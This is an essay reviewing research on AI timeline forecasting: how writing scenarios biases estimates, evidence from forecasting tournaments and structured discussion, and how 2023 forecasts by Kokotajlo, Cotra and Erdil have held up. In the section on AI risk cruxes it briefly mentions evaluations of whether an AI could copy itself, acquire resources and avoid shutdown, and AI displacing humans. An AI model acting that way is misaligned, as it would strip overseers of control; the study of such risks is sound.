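Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2030, a 40% chance of arriving between 2031 and 2040, and a 30% chance of arriving later or never. After writing a vivid story for each period, she raises these estimates to 45%, 50% and 40%, which add up to an impossible 135%. Scaling them back to a total of 100% gives 33%, 37% and 30%, close to her original forecast. But if the workshop's organizers had asked her for only the early story, she would have ended up with a 45% forecast for AGI by 2030 and no total to reveal the problem.

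The baseball forecasts suggest that people can make this mistake before they write anything. The fans who explained nothing gave the Expos a 46% chance, yet on average they ranked the Phillies slightly higher. If they had also given the Phillies at least 46%, only 8% would have been left for the other five teams, four of which they considered reasonable contenders. Hirt and Markman asked only for the probability of an Expos win, so the Phillies figure is a guess. The possibility is still a reason to ask for the whole distribution every time, before anyone starts writing.

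Cotra handled this problem well in 2023. She found both Kokotajlo's fast world and Erdil's slow one plausible, but she gave the two extremes 25% and 15% and left 60% for everything in between.

### Hofstadter's law and the planning fallacy

The participants in the 2023 dialogue also disagreed about how to correct a date reached by imagining the steps toward it. Cotra and Erdil both thought that Kokotajlo had not allowed enough for Hofstadter's law, the half-joking rule that things always take longer than you expect, even when you take the law into account.

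Kokotajlo suggested that the others treated the law as a multiplier, whereas he would add about three years. Erdil agreed that he would multiply, and said he would do so for forecasts about anything. He thought adding a fixed number of years was a poor method unless there was a strong reason for it in a particular field.

The choice between adding three years and doubling matters much more for long forecasts than for short ones. If a forecaster first thinks of 13 years, adding three gives 16 and doubling gives 26. If she first thinks of two years, adding three gives five and doubling gives four. For first guesses under three years, adding three is the more cautious rule.

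Kokotajlo reasoned that Hofstadter's law was basically the planning fallacy, the tendency to predict that a task will be finished sooner than it is, even when similar tasks ran late. He thought it applied to forecasts that come mainly from imagining a series of steps, not to forecasts that extrapolate a trend. He argued that nobody looks at a graph of computer chips steadily improving and halves its slope to allow for Hofstadter's law. He thought scenarios with short timelines were more like plans and those with long timelines more like extrapolations.

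He did multiply in a sense, but only for the short scenarios. He could easily imagine AGI arriving in 2025, about two years away, and he doubled that to get his median of 2027. Adding three years would have given 2028. Habryka records that he was open to adding a few more years to his timeline, but found it very implausible that he should add 15.

Cotra had raised a related worry earlier. A post about bets on self-driving cars had made her wary of concluding that something is only a few years away because one can see how to do it, and she suspected Kokotajlo of doing this. He partly agreed, and blamed the planning fallacy, among other errors, for his mistaken belief that some company would rush to build AGI.

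In a typical experiment on the planning fallacy, students predict when they will finish a task, and most finish later. The usual explanation is that they picture the steps ahead and pay too little attention to how long earlier work took. This supports Kokotajlo's view that a date built from imagined steps needs a correction, and it applies directly to staged scenarios. It doesn't support his exemption for trends, because the students weren't extrapolating trends. It also doesn't show whether to add time to a forecast or multiply it when the event is decades away, because the experiments use short tasks such as term papers.

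His distinction is also hard to apply, because most AI timeline forecasts mix trends and steps. Suppose a forecaster extrapolates the growth in computing power and expects it to reach the level AGI needs in six years. She then imagines two more years of engineering to build a working system. If she doubles only the engineering time, her forecast is ten years, but if she doubles everything, it is sixteen. The six years also depend on an argument about what future systems will be able to do, because she needs one to estimate how much computing power AGI requires. The growth trend may be well measured, but computing power could reach the estimated level on schedule without producing AGI.

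Erdil's rule makes most sense as a claim about track records. If ambitious forecasts of new technology are usually too early by some factor, that factor is a good starting point for correcting a forecast, whatever method produced it. To defend the rule for AI, he would need a fair collection of earlier forecasts, including ones based on trends. Without that, doubling is as much a judgement as adding three years. I think the experiments support Kokotajlo's view of where a correction is most clearly needed, but they don't show whether his own correction was large enough.

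### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

Most of this research measures how much people's estimates change. Testing whether thinking in scenarios makes forecasts more accurate requires scoring many predictions against events. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports such a test, supported by an American intelligence research agency. In the first year, researchers randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to receive training in probability, about 45 minutes of training in scenarios, or no training. The volunteers then forecast real events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012.

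The scenario training taught people to think of new futures, take more possibilities seriously and draw decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change, telling incoherent stories and giving rival outcomes probabilities that added up to more than one. The probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, extrapolate trends and watch for overconfidence.

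These are the average first-year Brier scores for people who worked alone. The scale runs from 0 to 2, twice the range of the one used earlier, and lower is still better.

| Training | Forecasts made in a question's first week | In the middle two weeks | In the last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenarios | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Across all the conditions, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with no training, and people with probability training were more accurate than either group. The benefit of scenario training was small. On questions with two possible answers, a forecaster who always gave 53% to the outcome that occurred would score about 0.44, and one who always gave it about 55% would score about 0.41.

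In the table, the scenario training seems to have helped mainly in the first and last weeks, and Mellers and colleagues found a similar first-week gain among people who worked in groups. An early gain would make sense if thinking of alternatives helps most when there is little evidence, as is certainly the case with AGI. But the questions stayed open for only 102 days on average, and none for much more than a year, so forecasts made in their first week are weak evidence about forecasts for 2035.

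Over four years of these tournaments, *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training against common biases improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. Scenario training's first-week improvement, from 0.44 to 0.41, was about 7%, which is within that range. In the middle weeks it did not help people working alone. The researchers dropped scenario training from the second year of the tournament and kept the probability training.

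The comparison between the two courses is the most useful result for anyone choosing a short training. Both took the same time, so the advantage of probability training can't come from extra effort alone. The result also bears on the argument between Kokotajlo and Erdil, because the better course taught people both to extrapolate trends and to look at how similar cases had turned out. But the researchers tested each course as a whole, so we can't tell which lessons helped. The scenario course may have helped because people imagined more futures or because it reminded them that probabilities must add up to 100%.

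Mellers and colleagues taught people to think of several futures and did not require anyone to write a long account of the one they expected, so the study did not test median scenarios. Their result mildly supports writing a set of scenarios at different percentiles, or the tree of scenarios that Kokotajlo has said he wants. It is not evidence that writing a single best guess improves a forecast.

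A good exercise might also make people look for more evidence, but the results on this are mixed. Litchfield and Fan gave people the problem of a manager at a burger chain whose staff keep stealing food, without a list of possible answers. Those who came up with several explanations produced more detailed alternatives and were more willing to put off acting while they looked for information. But having several good explanations could also make people feel that they needed no more data. A forecaster with three polished scenarios may be tempted to stop there instead of using the gaps between them to decide what to investigate next. Litchfield and Fan also call rigorous studies of scenario planning scarce and name only three.

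### From baseball fans to AI forecasters

Some differences between AI forecasters and the people in these experiments should make the forecasters less easily influenced by the scenarios they write. In Hirt and Markman's football experiment, students who knew more about the sport were less influenced by the explanation they wrote. Among the baseball fans who explained only an Expos win, those who did better on a quiz gave the Expos lower chances, though they may simply have thought less of the team. Someone who has spent hundreds of hours on AI timelines already knows many arguments on each side, so one more story should influence her less than it would a student who has just read about two invented teams.

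This protection is only partial. The baseball fans had volunteered because they knew the game, and their average forecast still rose by 23 points. The analysts in Istanbul forecast for a living. Baseball fans see several teams win and lose every year, so they can learn how often a convincing case for a team turns out to be wrong. Nobody has seen AGI arrive, so an AI forecaster has much less experience for judging a good story.

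People in the experiments also spent much less time on their scenarios than forecasters often do. They wrote for a few minutes and gave their estimates straight afterwards, whereas a workshop lasts an afternoon or a day, and the team behind AI 2027 worked on one story for more than half a year. Over that time, the effect might wear off as writers discover problems in their story, or grow as they get used to it. People's confidence in a theory they had explained lasted a week, so I doubt the effect always fades by the next morning, but a week is still very short compared with a project like AI 2027.

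In the experiments, unlike the workshops, the researchers also chose the ending. They told the fans to explain an Expos win, whether or not the fans expected one. Readers of a published scenario similarly picture a future that someone else chose. They are also probably less expert than its writers, and they usually read one scenario without writing a rival. I therefore expect that AI 2027 moved its readers' forecasts more than its writers' forecasts.

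People who write their own scenarios may have some further protection. Hirt and Markman mention a 1994 study by Koehler in which people who came up with their own hypotheses before making predictions considered more alternatives and were less overconfident than people who only judged hypotheses they were given. This is encouraging for workshops, but listing several hypotheses is different from picking a single future and spending 75 minutes filling it in.

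A writer who sets her scenario at her own median date is more likely to become too sure of that date than to move it, because the story ends where she already expected it to. If picturing 2032 in detail makes 2032 seem more probable, the years around it gain probability and the distant years lose it. Her forecast could become much too narrow while her median stayed the same. Recording only medians before and after the writing would not detect this change.

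## What do experiments show about forecasters discussing their disagreements?

Someone who disagrees with a forecaster is well placed to notice where the forecaster's own scenario has misled her, and a dialogue or workshop lets that person point it out. When researchers can check the answers within a year or so, people who discuss their reasons usually forecast better than people who work alone. But two projects on the long-term risks of AI found that months of discussion hardly narrowed the disagreement between the two sides.

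Discussion should be compared with a much easier method, asking people separately and averaging their answers. In the 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil started from credences of 50%, 20% and 6% in "AGI by 2027", an average of about 25%. Whether or not AGI arrives by then, that average forecast will have a Brier score about 0.07 better, on the scale from 0 to 2, than the average of their three separate scores. Averaging works because some people guess too high and others too low, so part of the error cancels out. Discussion can also correct an error that most of the group shares, if one person knows better and the others listen, but it can spread one person's mistake to everybody.

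### Three procedures

In a Delphi exercise, the experts never meet. A facilitator sends them questions, collects their forecasts and reasons, and returns an anonymous summary to everyone. The experts revise their forecasts, and the cycle repeats for a few rounds. The result is usually the average or median of the last round. Because the forecasts are anonymous, the experts can't tell which one came from the most eminent panel member. The drawback, as OTexts' *The Delphi method* explains, is that the experts depend on the facilitator to pass on important information.

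Estimate-talk-estimate replaces the written summaries with a conversation. Each person privately writes down an estimate, the group talks, and each person privately writes down a second estimate. Writing the first estimate before the conversation keeps people from adopting whatever figure they hear first, and writing the second privately lets someone who kept quiet disagree with the group.

The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", combines features of both. As Hemming describes it in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, the organisers recruit a varied group of experts, who each investigate the problem alone and give a private first estimate. The organisers then show them the group's answers, and a facilitator leads a discussion. Everyone gives a second anonymous estimate, and the organisers combine these second estimates mathematically.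 The experts don't have to agree at any point.

Delphi has the longest experimental record. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright reviewed studies that compared it with other methods. Delphi groups did better than averages of separate estimates in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, also with two ties. Excluding ties, a method with no advantage would win at least 12 of 14 comparisons less than 1% of the time, and at least five of six about 11% of the time. The evidence that Delphi beats simple averaging is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it beats ordinary discussion. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it beats other structured procedures.

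A count of wins doesn't show how large the improvement was, and the studies differed a good deal. Rowe (2001) warned that researchers often used simplified versions of Delphi in the laboratory, with different kinds of panelists and feedback. On a harsh reading, the studies tested different techniques under the same name.

The evidence on IDEA comes from forecasts of geopolitical events. In *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017) found that IDEA performed well compared with both an equally weighted average and a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. A related paper, *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, examined the concern that discussion leads experts to make the same mistakes. The experts' estimates did become less independent, but only modestly, and the gain in group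 accuracy compensated for this.

### One minute of debate

Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested discussion on 5,180 audience members at a public event in Buenos Aires. A speaker asked eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave people 20 seconds to answer each one alone. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions alone again.

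People's individual errors fell by an average of 31% on the questions they had discussed. Answering a second time wasn't enough to explain the gain, because averages of people's answers to the undiscussed questions improved by less than 3%. The average of four groups' agreed answers had about half the error of the average of 1,400 people's first guesses.

The discussions made people within a group more alike, as critics of group judgement would expect, but also made the groups differ more from one another. Averaging the estimates of five people from different groups was therefore more accurate than averaging those of five people who had talked together, and cut the error by a further 26%.

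The groups' agreed answers were better than the average of their members' first guesses only when they came from three or more groups. For forecasting AGI, it might therefore be better to hold several short dialogues with different people and average the results than to hold one long dialogue among three people.

The groups seem to have done more than follow whoever sounded surest. Their answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the seven simple rules the researchers tried, including taking the median and adopting the most confident member's guess. In a second experiment, 100 students rated how they had reached agreement. "We shared arguments and reasoned together" scored highest, at 7.7 out of 10, although following people who sounded confident also scored above 6 on most questions.

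These questions are much easier than a timeline forecast. Someone in a group of five may know how tall a nearby building is, or remember a related fact, and the others can recognise that it helps, but nobody already knows the date of AGI. Navajas and colleagues limited their conclusion to general-knowledge questions, where it is easy to judge whether a group's answer is right.

### Teams that forecast real events

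The tournament that tested scenario training also tested teams, using questions about the future. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone but see the distribution of other people's forecasts, or to work in online teams of up to 25. Team members could exchange reasons, criticism and news, but each submitted their own forecast. The first-year Brier scores below are for people without training in probability or scenarios, on the same scale from 0 to 2.

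| Way of working | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, but seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| In a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Seeing other people's forecasts helped a little, and belonging to a team helped considerably more. Teams must have gained something besides the chance to move their forecasts towards the middle of the group, because people who saw the distribution of forecasts could do that too. Moving towards the middle can improve the average individual score without anyone learning anything about the question.

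Much of the teams' advantage probably came from sharing information. Team members shared articles and explained their reasoning, and those who commented more were somewhat more accurate, with a correlation of about 0.2, though people who care about a question may both comment more and forecast better. The researchers had also taught the teams to demand good evidence and criticise each other constructively, so discussion may not explain the whole advantage. Money probably didn't drive the result, because everyone who made enough forecasts in the first year received $150 regardless of accuracy, though leader boards gave people some reason to compete.

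In the table's first-year scores, teams had almost no advantage in the first week of a question and their largest in the last week, when there was plenty of news to share. The pattern was less clear in the second year. In the first week, untrained people scored 0.38 in teams and 0.46 alone, but the gap was only 0.02 among people with probability training. AI timeline forecasters are in something like the first week of a very long question, so discussion will probably help them less than the late scores suggest.

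In the second year the researchers also put the 60 best performers into five elite teams and called them superforecasters. Their scores were 0.25, 0.19 and 0.07, far better than anyone else's. They made 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary teams, so talent, effort and skilled teammates all contributed, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

Teams can also be wrong together. One question asked whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the rate of such events in similar periods, and lowered their estimates as the deadline approached. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, which made the answer yes. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working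 alone. Those scores correspond to steady forecasts of roughly 15% and 19%. The teams may have reasoned well and been unlucky, but when members of a group share a good argument for a low forecast, few of them will disagree with it.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Most disagreements about AI have no set date by which news will settle them. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to such questions because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term proxies are hard to find. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a different kind of tournament with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and disease.

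*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite these incentives and four months of discussion.

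The disagreement was largest over AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The two groups were much closer on when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with experts forecasting 2030 and superforecasters 2035.

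The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions with answers by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, so neither group has had much reason so far to defer to the other.

Some readers thought the tournament wasn't a fair test of discussion. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of debate alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. One participant said that engagement within teams fell as the tournament went on. Another hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

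### Eight weeks between sceptics and the concerned

The institute designed its next study partly to answer these complaints. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were concerned that it might. An existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well.

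In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The institute paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes together. The sceptics also read a recommended series of essays on AI, and most attended three question sessions with experts.

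| Chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians narrowed by about a fifth in percentage points. The concerned group's median odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 200 times at the end. The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so as a group they didn't clearly move in either direction. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them.

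Even this movement was partly due to outside events. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention to AI. Three of the six who became less worried said they now expected a better policy response. Only one clearly cited an improved argument, about how often other species had died out after humans arrived. There was no similar group that followed the news but skipped the debates, so we can't tell how much the debates added.

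Misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap very well. In a survey at the end, each side described the other side's best arguments much as that side did. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group, and six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics. Some people still felt misunderstood, though, and a person can summarise an argument without appreciating its strength.

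### Why the cruxes explained so little

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. The organisers turned the most promising 33 into questions for quick forecasts of about ten minutes each, and then four into questions on which people spent about an hour. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself independently, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

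A small example shows why such figures are so low. Suppose Ann gives a catastrophe a 25% chance and Bob gives it 1%. Both think a certain warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. Ann would move to 45% if it appeared and 20% if it didn't, while Bob would move to 4.2% or 0.2%. Their gap is 24 points now. It would be 40.8 points with the warning sign and 19.8 without it, and

0.2 × 40.8 + 0.8 × 19.8 = 24.

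When two forecasters agree on the probability of a crux, learning the answer doesn't, on average, bring their forecasts closer together. Each person's expected future forecast has to equal their current one, so the expected gap can't shrink. It can grow if one of the possible answers would reverse which of them has the higher forecast.

A good crux for closing a gap therefore has to be something the two people expect to turn out differently. Suppose Ann gives another sign a 60% chance of appearing, and would move her forecast to 35% if it did and 10% if it didn't. Bob gives the sign a 10% chance, and would move to 5.5% or 0.5%. The gap between their forecasts would be 29.5 points if the sign appeared and 9.5 if it didn't. If the true chance of the sign appearing is 35%, halfway between their estimates, the expected gap falls from 24 points to 16.5.

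In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about near-term AI developments but disagreed about extinction. When people's short-term expectations are that similar, no short-term crux will resolve most of their disagreement about extinction, however well the questions are written. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* similarly argues that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would bring them much closer, because otherwise they would already disagree less. Several cruxes together might do more, but the institute didn't ask how people would respond to combinations.

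The same arithmetic applies to Kokotajlo's staged scenario. The three participants gave no probabilities for its stages, so a reader can't tell whether to expect their forecasts to converge as events unfold.

The two groups also cared about different evidence. The concerned participants' best cruxes were mostly about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Vague wording caused trouble here as well. When asked about an AI resisting shutdown, a worried person may picture it defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture a technicality. Erdil's answer at Kokotajlo's fifth stage similarly depended on how he interpreted it.

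Progress in many AI capabilities and the near-term economic effects of AI were weak cruxes, although people often argue about them. This result is about risk and doesn't carry over directly to timelines. If AI automated AI research by 2028, that would be strong evidence that AI would soon automate other work, even if it changed no one's mind about extinction. A project on timelines might well find better short-term cruxes than this one did.

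### What the risk studies reveal about dates

The adversarial collaboration included a few questions about timing. In one, participants forecast whether AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% chance and the median concerned participant 88%. The two groups could still disagree about when it would happen, because a forecaster who expects such AI in 2030 and one who expects it in 2075 could both give it a 90% chance by 2100.

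The two groups disagreed widely about a later milestone, when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics seem to have doubted that very capable AI would soon become very powerful. Rosenberg and colleagues report that some sceptics expected a long tail of tasks to still need people, and thought AI would need physical as well as intellectual abilities to do severe damage.

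The wording makes the 405-year gap hard to interpret. A reader of the institute's summary asked whether the milestone includes a world where people defer to AI advisers who faithfully represent their interests, or one where people gradually turn themselves into AIs. Two forecasters who agreed about the technology but answered that question differently could give very different dates.

The two groups' disagreement about risk was partly about timing. When the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or human well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it much more evenly across the thousand years. Changing both the deadline and the definition of a bad outcome removed most of a disagreement that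 eight weeks of argument had barely reduced.

The two groups' remaining disagreement was partly about how to judge evidence. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Erdil had given similar reasons for his long timeline. Discussions of timelines may reach the same impasse, because no benchmark result due next year can settle how far to trust such arguments.

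### Newer experiments, with people and machines

Scholars who test their rival theories together have had somewhat better results. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of them said someone had updated their beliefs, 24% said no one had, and 41% gave more complicated answers. They rarely abandoned their original theory, but often learned when it held and when the other side's did. Unlike timeline forecasters, these scholars could run an experiment and look at the result.

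Researchers have also begun to use language models in such arguments. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, scientists who disagreed about a question in psychology worked with AI assistance. An AI could help timeline forecasters in the same way, for instance by listing places where two people use one word for different milestones.

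Talking directly to a model can change minds too. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* cites earlier work showing that a conversation built around a person's own reasons substantially and durably weakened their belief in a conspiracy theory. The new study found an effect even when people thought they were talking to a human. But conspiracy theories are usually false, and a model can cite facts against them, whereas there are no facts yet about AGI in 2035. A model that could move a forecaster's median by five years might be moving it in the wrong direction, and we could only find out by scoring the forecast.

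*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is about accuracy, and its title gives the main result. The human judges worked in groups of three or four, about as many people as took part in the 2023 dialogue. The paper cites earlier findings that small groups can be more likely than large ones to reach the truth when people share a bias, depending on how strong the bias is. If weaker models don't correct themselves through debate, a forecaster who wants a sceptical opponent should be wary of using several copies of a weak model.

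### How the 2023 dialogue compares

| | 2023 dialogue | Delphi | IDEA | AI risk collaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts before discussion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Form of discussion | Three hours of shared writing | Anonymous summaries | Conversation with a facilitator | Forum and video calls over eight weeks |
| Private forecasts afterwards | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Combined forecast | No | Yes | Yes | Medians for each side |

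The dialogue had several of the features that seem to make discussion useful. The participants gave reasons along with their numbers, Habryka moderated, and his opening question made them describe each other's views. The dialogue also corrected at least one misreading, when Kokotajlo learned that Cotra no longer held the position he was arguing against. Forecasters can't share information or clear up misunderstandings like this if their forecasts are simply averaged.

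The discussion lacked the steps that would have turned it into a better forecast. The participants didn't each give a second distribution in private, which would have taken only a few minutes and shown how much each person moved when the other two weren't watching. Nobody combined the three forecasts at the time, and Toby Ord suggested mixing them more than two years later. The participants also didn't agree on any short-term questions with precise wording and a scoring date.

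These additions would have shown readers what the conversation changed, but one group of three would still have been very weak evidence about accuracy. To test whether such dialogues help, an organiser would need many groups, some that talk and others whose members spend the same time working alone.

### Does this explain the preference for writing?

Workshop participants generally preferred writing scenarios to discussing them. None of these experiments compared the two activities, so they can't confirm that writing is more useful. They do suggest some reasons the discussions might have felt unproductive.

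Teams do best when their members have different information to share. People who attend an AI forecasting workshop have often read the same papers and followed the same arguments online, so they may learn little from each other. Mellers and colleagues also point to earlier research in which groups failed to look for information that only one member had. At a workshop, for example, two people may spend an hour on an argument they both know while a third, who has worked on chip supply, says little.

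Participants may also have noticed that talking wasn't changing anyone's mind. If 31 to 80 hours of work led to so little movement in 2023, a session of an hour or two would probably not lead to much. A scenario at least gives participants something to keep. This explanation fits the feedback, but so does the possibility that they simply disliked the conditional questions.

People's preferences are a poor guide to what makes them accurate. More than half the participants in the adversarial collaboration were satisfied with the other side, yet the two sides' forecasts ended almost as far apart as they began. The audience in Buenos Aires became much more accurate after discussing each question for only one minute, a format few people would choose.

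There is better evidence that structured discussion improves accuracy than that writing one best-guess scenario does, though nearly all of the evidence for discussion comes from questions that resolved quickly. Organisers who cut the discussion because people enjoyed it less may be cutting the part that helps accuracy more. They could instead shorten it and ask for private forecasts before and after it.

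## How have the forecasts and scenarios held up?

Participants in the AI risk study hardly changed their views after eight weeks of argument, but Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo have changed theirs a good deal in response to three years of news. Because the three had written down dates, readers can now see what they got wrong and roughly by how much. Two events in Erdil's median scenario happened several times sooner than he expected. Most of Kokotajlo's six stages came late or haven't happened at all.

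### Erdil's median world

In November 2023, Erdil thought AI might win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and that individual AI companies might have revenue of around $30 billion a year in ten years.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's six Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. This was 20 months after the dialogue, a third of the five years Erdil had allowed, though he had only said "maybe", so this was a loose guess. In a January 2025 comment under the dialogue that Habryka moderated, Erdil had already accepted that progress in maths and revenue was two or three times faster than he had expected. The 2022 tournament's experts and superforecasters were further off, with medians of 2030 and 2035, but they answered before ChatGPT existed.

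The revenue forecast missed by more. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out in the same thread that OpenAI had taken in $4 billion in 2024 and that AI companies' revenue was tripling each year, which would mean around $30 billion in 2026. His extrapolation held up well. OpenAI's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was about $20 billion at the end of 2025 and above $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). If it grew steadily in between, it passed $30 billion around May 2026, two and a half years after the dialogue. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July. A run rate is not revenue already earned, but counting only full-year revenue would delay the date by only months.

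It is too early to check the rest of Erdil's sketch. He expected training runs of 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ operations between 2028 and 2033, and an AI industry that would be valuable in 2033 but would not have transformed the economy. These predictions bear most on his long timeline. A company can earn $30 billion by selling tools to programmers while most remote jobs still need people, so the revenue miss is weaker evidence against his overall view than its size suggests.

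### Kokotajlo's six stages

One participant warned in 2023 that it would be hard to decide whether the stages had happened, and it has been hard for several of them. The stages came from a thought experiment, so the delays below are not errors in Kokotajlo's median forecast.

| Stage | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Better model than GPT-4, able to work a computer | First quarter of 2024 | Anthropic released a stronger model in March 2024, but its computer control came in October, about seven months late |
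| 2. General assistant that works unattended, "another ChatGPT moment" | Third quarter of 2024 | About a year late for programmers. General assistants were still struggling to find users in 2025 |
| 3. Bigger model that plays some video games decently at the first try | First quarter of 2025 | OpenAI released the bigger GPT-4.5 on time. The part about games is too vague to judge |
| 4. Model that keeps learning from its users, with claims of doubled productivity | Third quarter of 2025 | Claims of doubled coding speed existed by early 2026. The continual learning is too vague to judge |
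| 5. AI does basically all the research at its own company | First quarter of 2026 | Not reached on time |
| 6. Superintelligent AGI | Third quarter of 2026 | Not reached on time |

The games in stage 3 show why vague wording is a problem. In February 2025 Anthropic had a model play Pokémon Red, and it slowly beat three of the game's gym leaders. Someone could call that decent play at the first try or a clear failure, because the stage doesn't define a passing score.

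Whether stage 4 came true depends on how literally one reads it. Kokotajlo wrote that there would be "claims" of doubled productivity, and when Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, the median answer was that AI had doubled their coding output. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) treats this as evidence that AI research as a whole sped up by much less than a factor of two, because researchers also have to wait for computing power. METR found in a randomised trial that open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. So the claims exist, but productivity probably hadn't doubled by the third quarter of 2025.

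The best evidence on stage 5 is Kokotajlo's later forecast. In April 2026 he predicted that the Automated Coder, a less demanding milestone than automating a whole company's research, would arrive in mid-2028.

In January 2025, Greenblatt judged that the scenario had been substantially more bullish than what happened in 2024, though not by a huge amount. The gap grew after that, because the scenario placed its last two stages within a year after stage 4.

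Kokotajlo had said he would raise his probability of "AGI by 2027" from 50% to 90% if the first four stages came true. In early 2026, when versions of several of them had arrived, he gave only a 27% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2028, so his figure for the end of 2027 must have been no higher. The two milestones may not match exactly, but much of the difference must come from stages arriving late. The 2023 question covered only how people would update if each stage came on schedule, so the answers don't show how they would update if many things happened a year late, as they did.

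### How the three changed their forecasts

In November 2023, Erdil's median forecast for the automation of remote jobs was 40 years away. By January 2025 it was 30 years away, which moved the date from around 2065 to around 2055. Revenue had impressed him most, but he didn't cut his estimate by a factor of two or three, because he thought progress in handling long tasks and acting independently was still roughly on trend.

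In a recorded conversation in 2025, his Epoch colleague Matthew Barnett asked Erdil why, if he kept shortening his timelines, he didn't move all the way to 10 or 15 years at once. Erdil answered that maths and coding had advanced quickly, but the ability to carry out ordinary work had shown no comparable trend. That is a reason to discount some kinds of progress. Barnett still had a point, because a forecaster who expects to hold an earlier date next year should hold it now. Erdil could have been surprised several times without expecting the next surprise, but a long run of surprises in one direction should still make a forecaster suspicious of his starting point.

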